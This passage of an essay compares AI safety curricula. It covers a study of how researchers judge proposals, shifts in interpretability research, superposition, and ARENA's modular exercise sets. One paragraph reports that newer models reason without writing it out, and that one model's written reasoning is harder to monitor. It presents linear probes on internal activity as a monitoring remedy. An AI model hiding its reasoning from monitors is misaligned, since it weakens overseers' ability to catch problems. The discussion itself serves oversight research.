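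Researchers judging alone agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% only for judgements that a researcher had made after discussion and with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept the pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate that researchers agree with the chosen answers for the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time.

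The 77% therefore describes the easiest comparisons. It is also somewhat rough, because Baig and colleagues combined scores from different people for the many pairs where no other researcher had scored both proposals. Only 50 of the 92 pairs had been scored in full by a second researcher, and the figure for those is 83%. A teacher could probably build a useful exercise from such clear cases, as long as students understood that most real choices are harder. AI can't yet mark such an exercise, since the best model in the study matched the chosen answers only 60% of the time.

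A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal. The schedule confirms this, with 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion for every 15 proposals. A supervisor would normally spend longer on a student's plan. The proposals were also machine-written, and some judges were working outside their speciality. Even in established sciences, experts often disagree about which projects deserve support. Nobody ran this test on quantum information researchers in 1997, and they might have done no better.

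The reasons for disagreement matter more for a curriculum than the percentages. From recordings of the discussions, Baig and colleagues attributed 17% of the disagreements to one person misreading a proposal and 9% to one person not knowing about earlier work, which a common reading list could help with. Another 21% came from people giving different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success, and 23% from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work on future AI systems. A curriculum could reduce the last group by giving everyone the same expectations, but if those expectations were wrong, the researchers would agree more without judging any better. In quantum information, by contrast, someone who doubted that the nine-qubit code worked could check the proof.

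### Foundations that last

Interpretability is in all three syllabuses in the table, so it is a good test of how long the material lasts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed above all to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them down into components with clear meanings. Over the past year it has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues described moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Nanda and another member of that team, Arthur Conmy, were guest speakers at ARENA the following month.

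Some of what students learned remains useful when the aim changes. One of Lindsey's reasons for the change is that reading what a model writes may become a less effective way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it more urgent to inspect a model's internal activity directly. ARENA's January course taught linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect from that activity, for example, whether a statement is true. A participant who learned about probes to help reverse-engineer a model can now use them to monitor one.

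The theory ARENA taught is less secure. It included superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. If that is right, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study them. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to break the first one's activity down into single concepts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers, including its author, Cammarata, misread the main evidence for superposition.

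The evidence for superposition came partly from InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata attributes this to the model's design and weak tools, and reports that 99–100% of the layer's neurons are easy to interpret once the network is given ordinary later improvements, with no change in its size or training data. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) finds that neurons in language models are also easier to describe and predict than researchers had thought. Cammarata, who also co-authored that paper, calls the larger argument a working hypothesis, so it would be too early to remove superposition from a course. But a textbook that had presented it as established in 2024 would now need a correction. Nielsen and Chuang ran less of this risk because they concentrated on proven results.

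Some parts of AI safety should last longer. The policy gradient theorem will still be true if developers stop using RLHF. Hendrycks's opening categories, such as malicious use and competitive races, don't depend on how any particular model works. Barak's emphasis on scale may also age well, since it trains students to ask whether a safeguard will still work on a more capable system. Claims about what current models can do are the most likely to become outdated, but a course on AI safety can hardly leave them out.

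ARENA's exerc sets are easy to replace individually. ARENA recently added eight, five of them in a new chapter on alignment science. It recommends building a transformer before trying any of them and suggests an introduction to interpretability for some, but the chapter's five sets don't strictly depend on one another. If one goes out of date, ARENA can drop it without rewriting the rest. In Nielsen and Chuang's book, by contrast, a reader who skipped quantum circuits could not follow Shor's algorithm. That made the book harder to revise, but it also meant that anyone who had reached the algorithm could be expected to know the earlier material.
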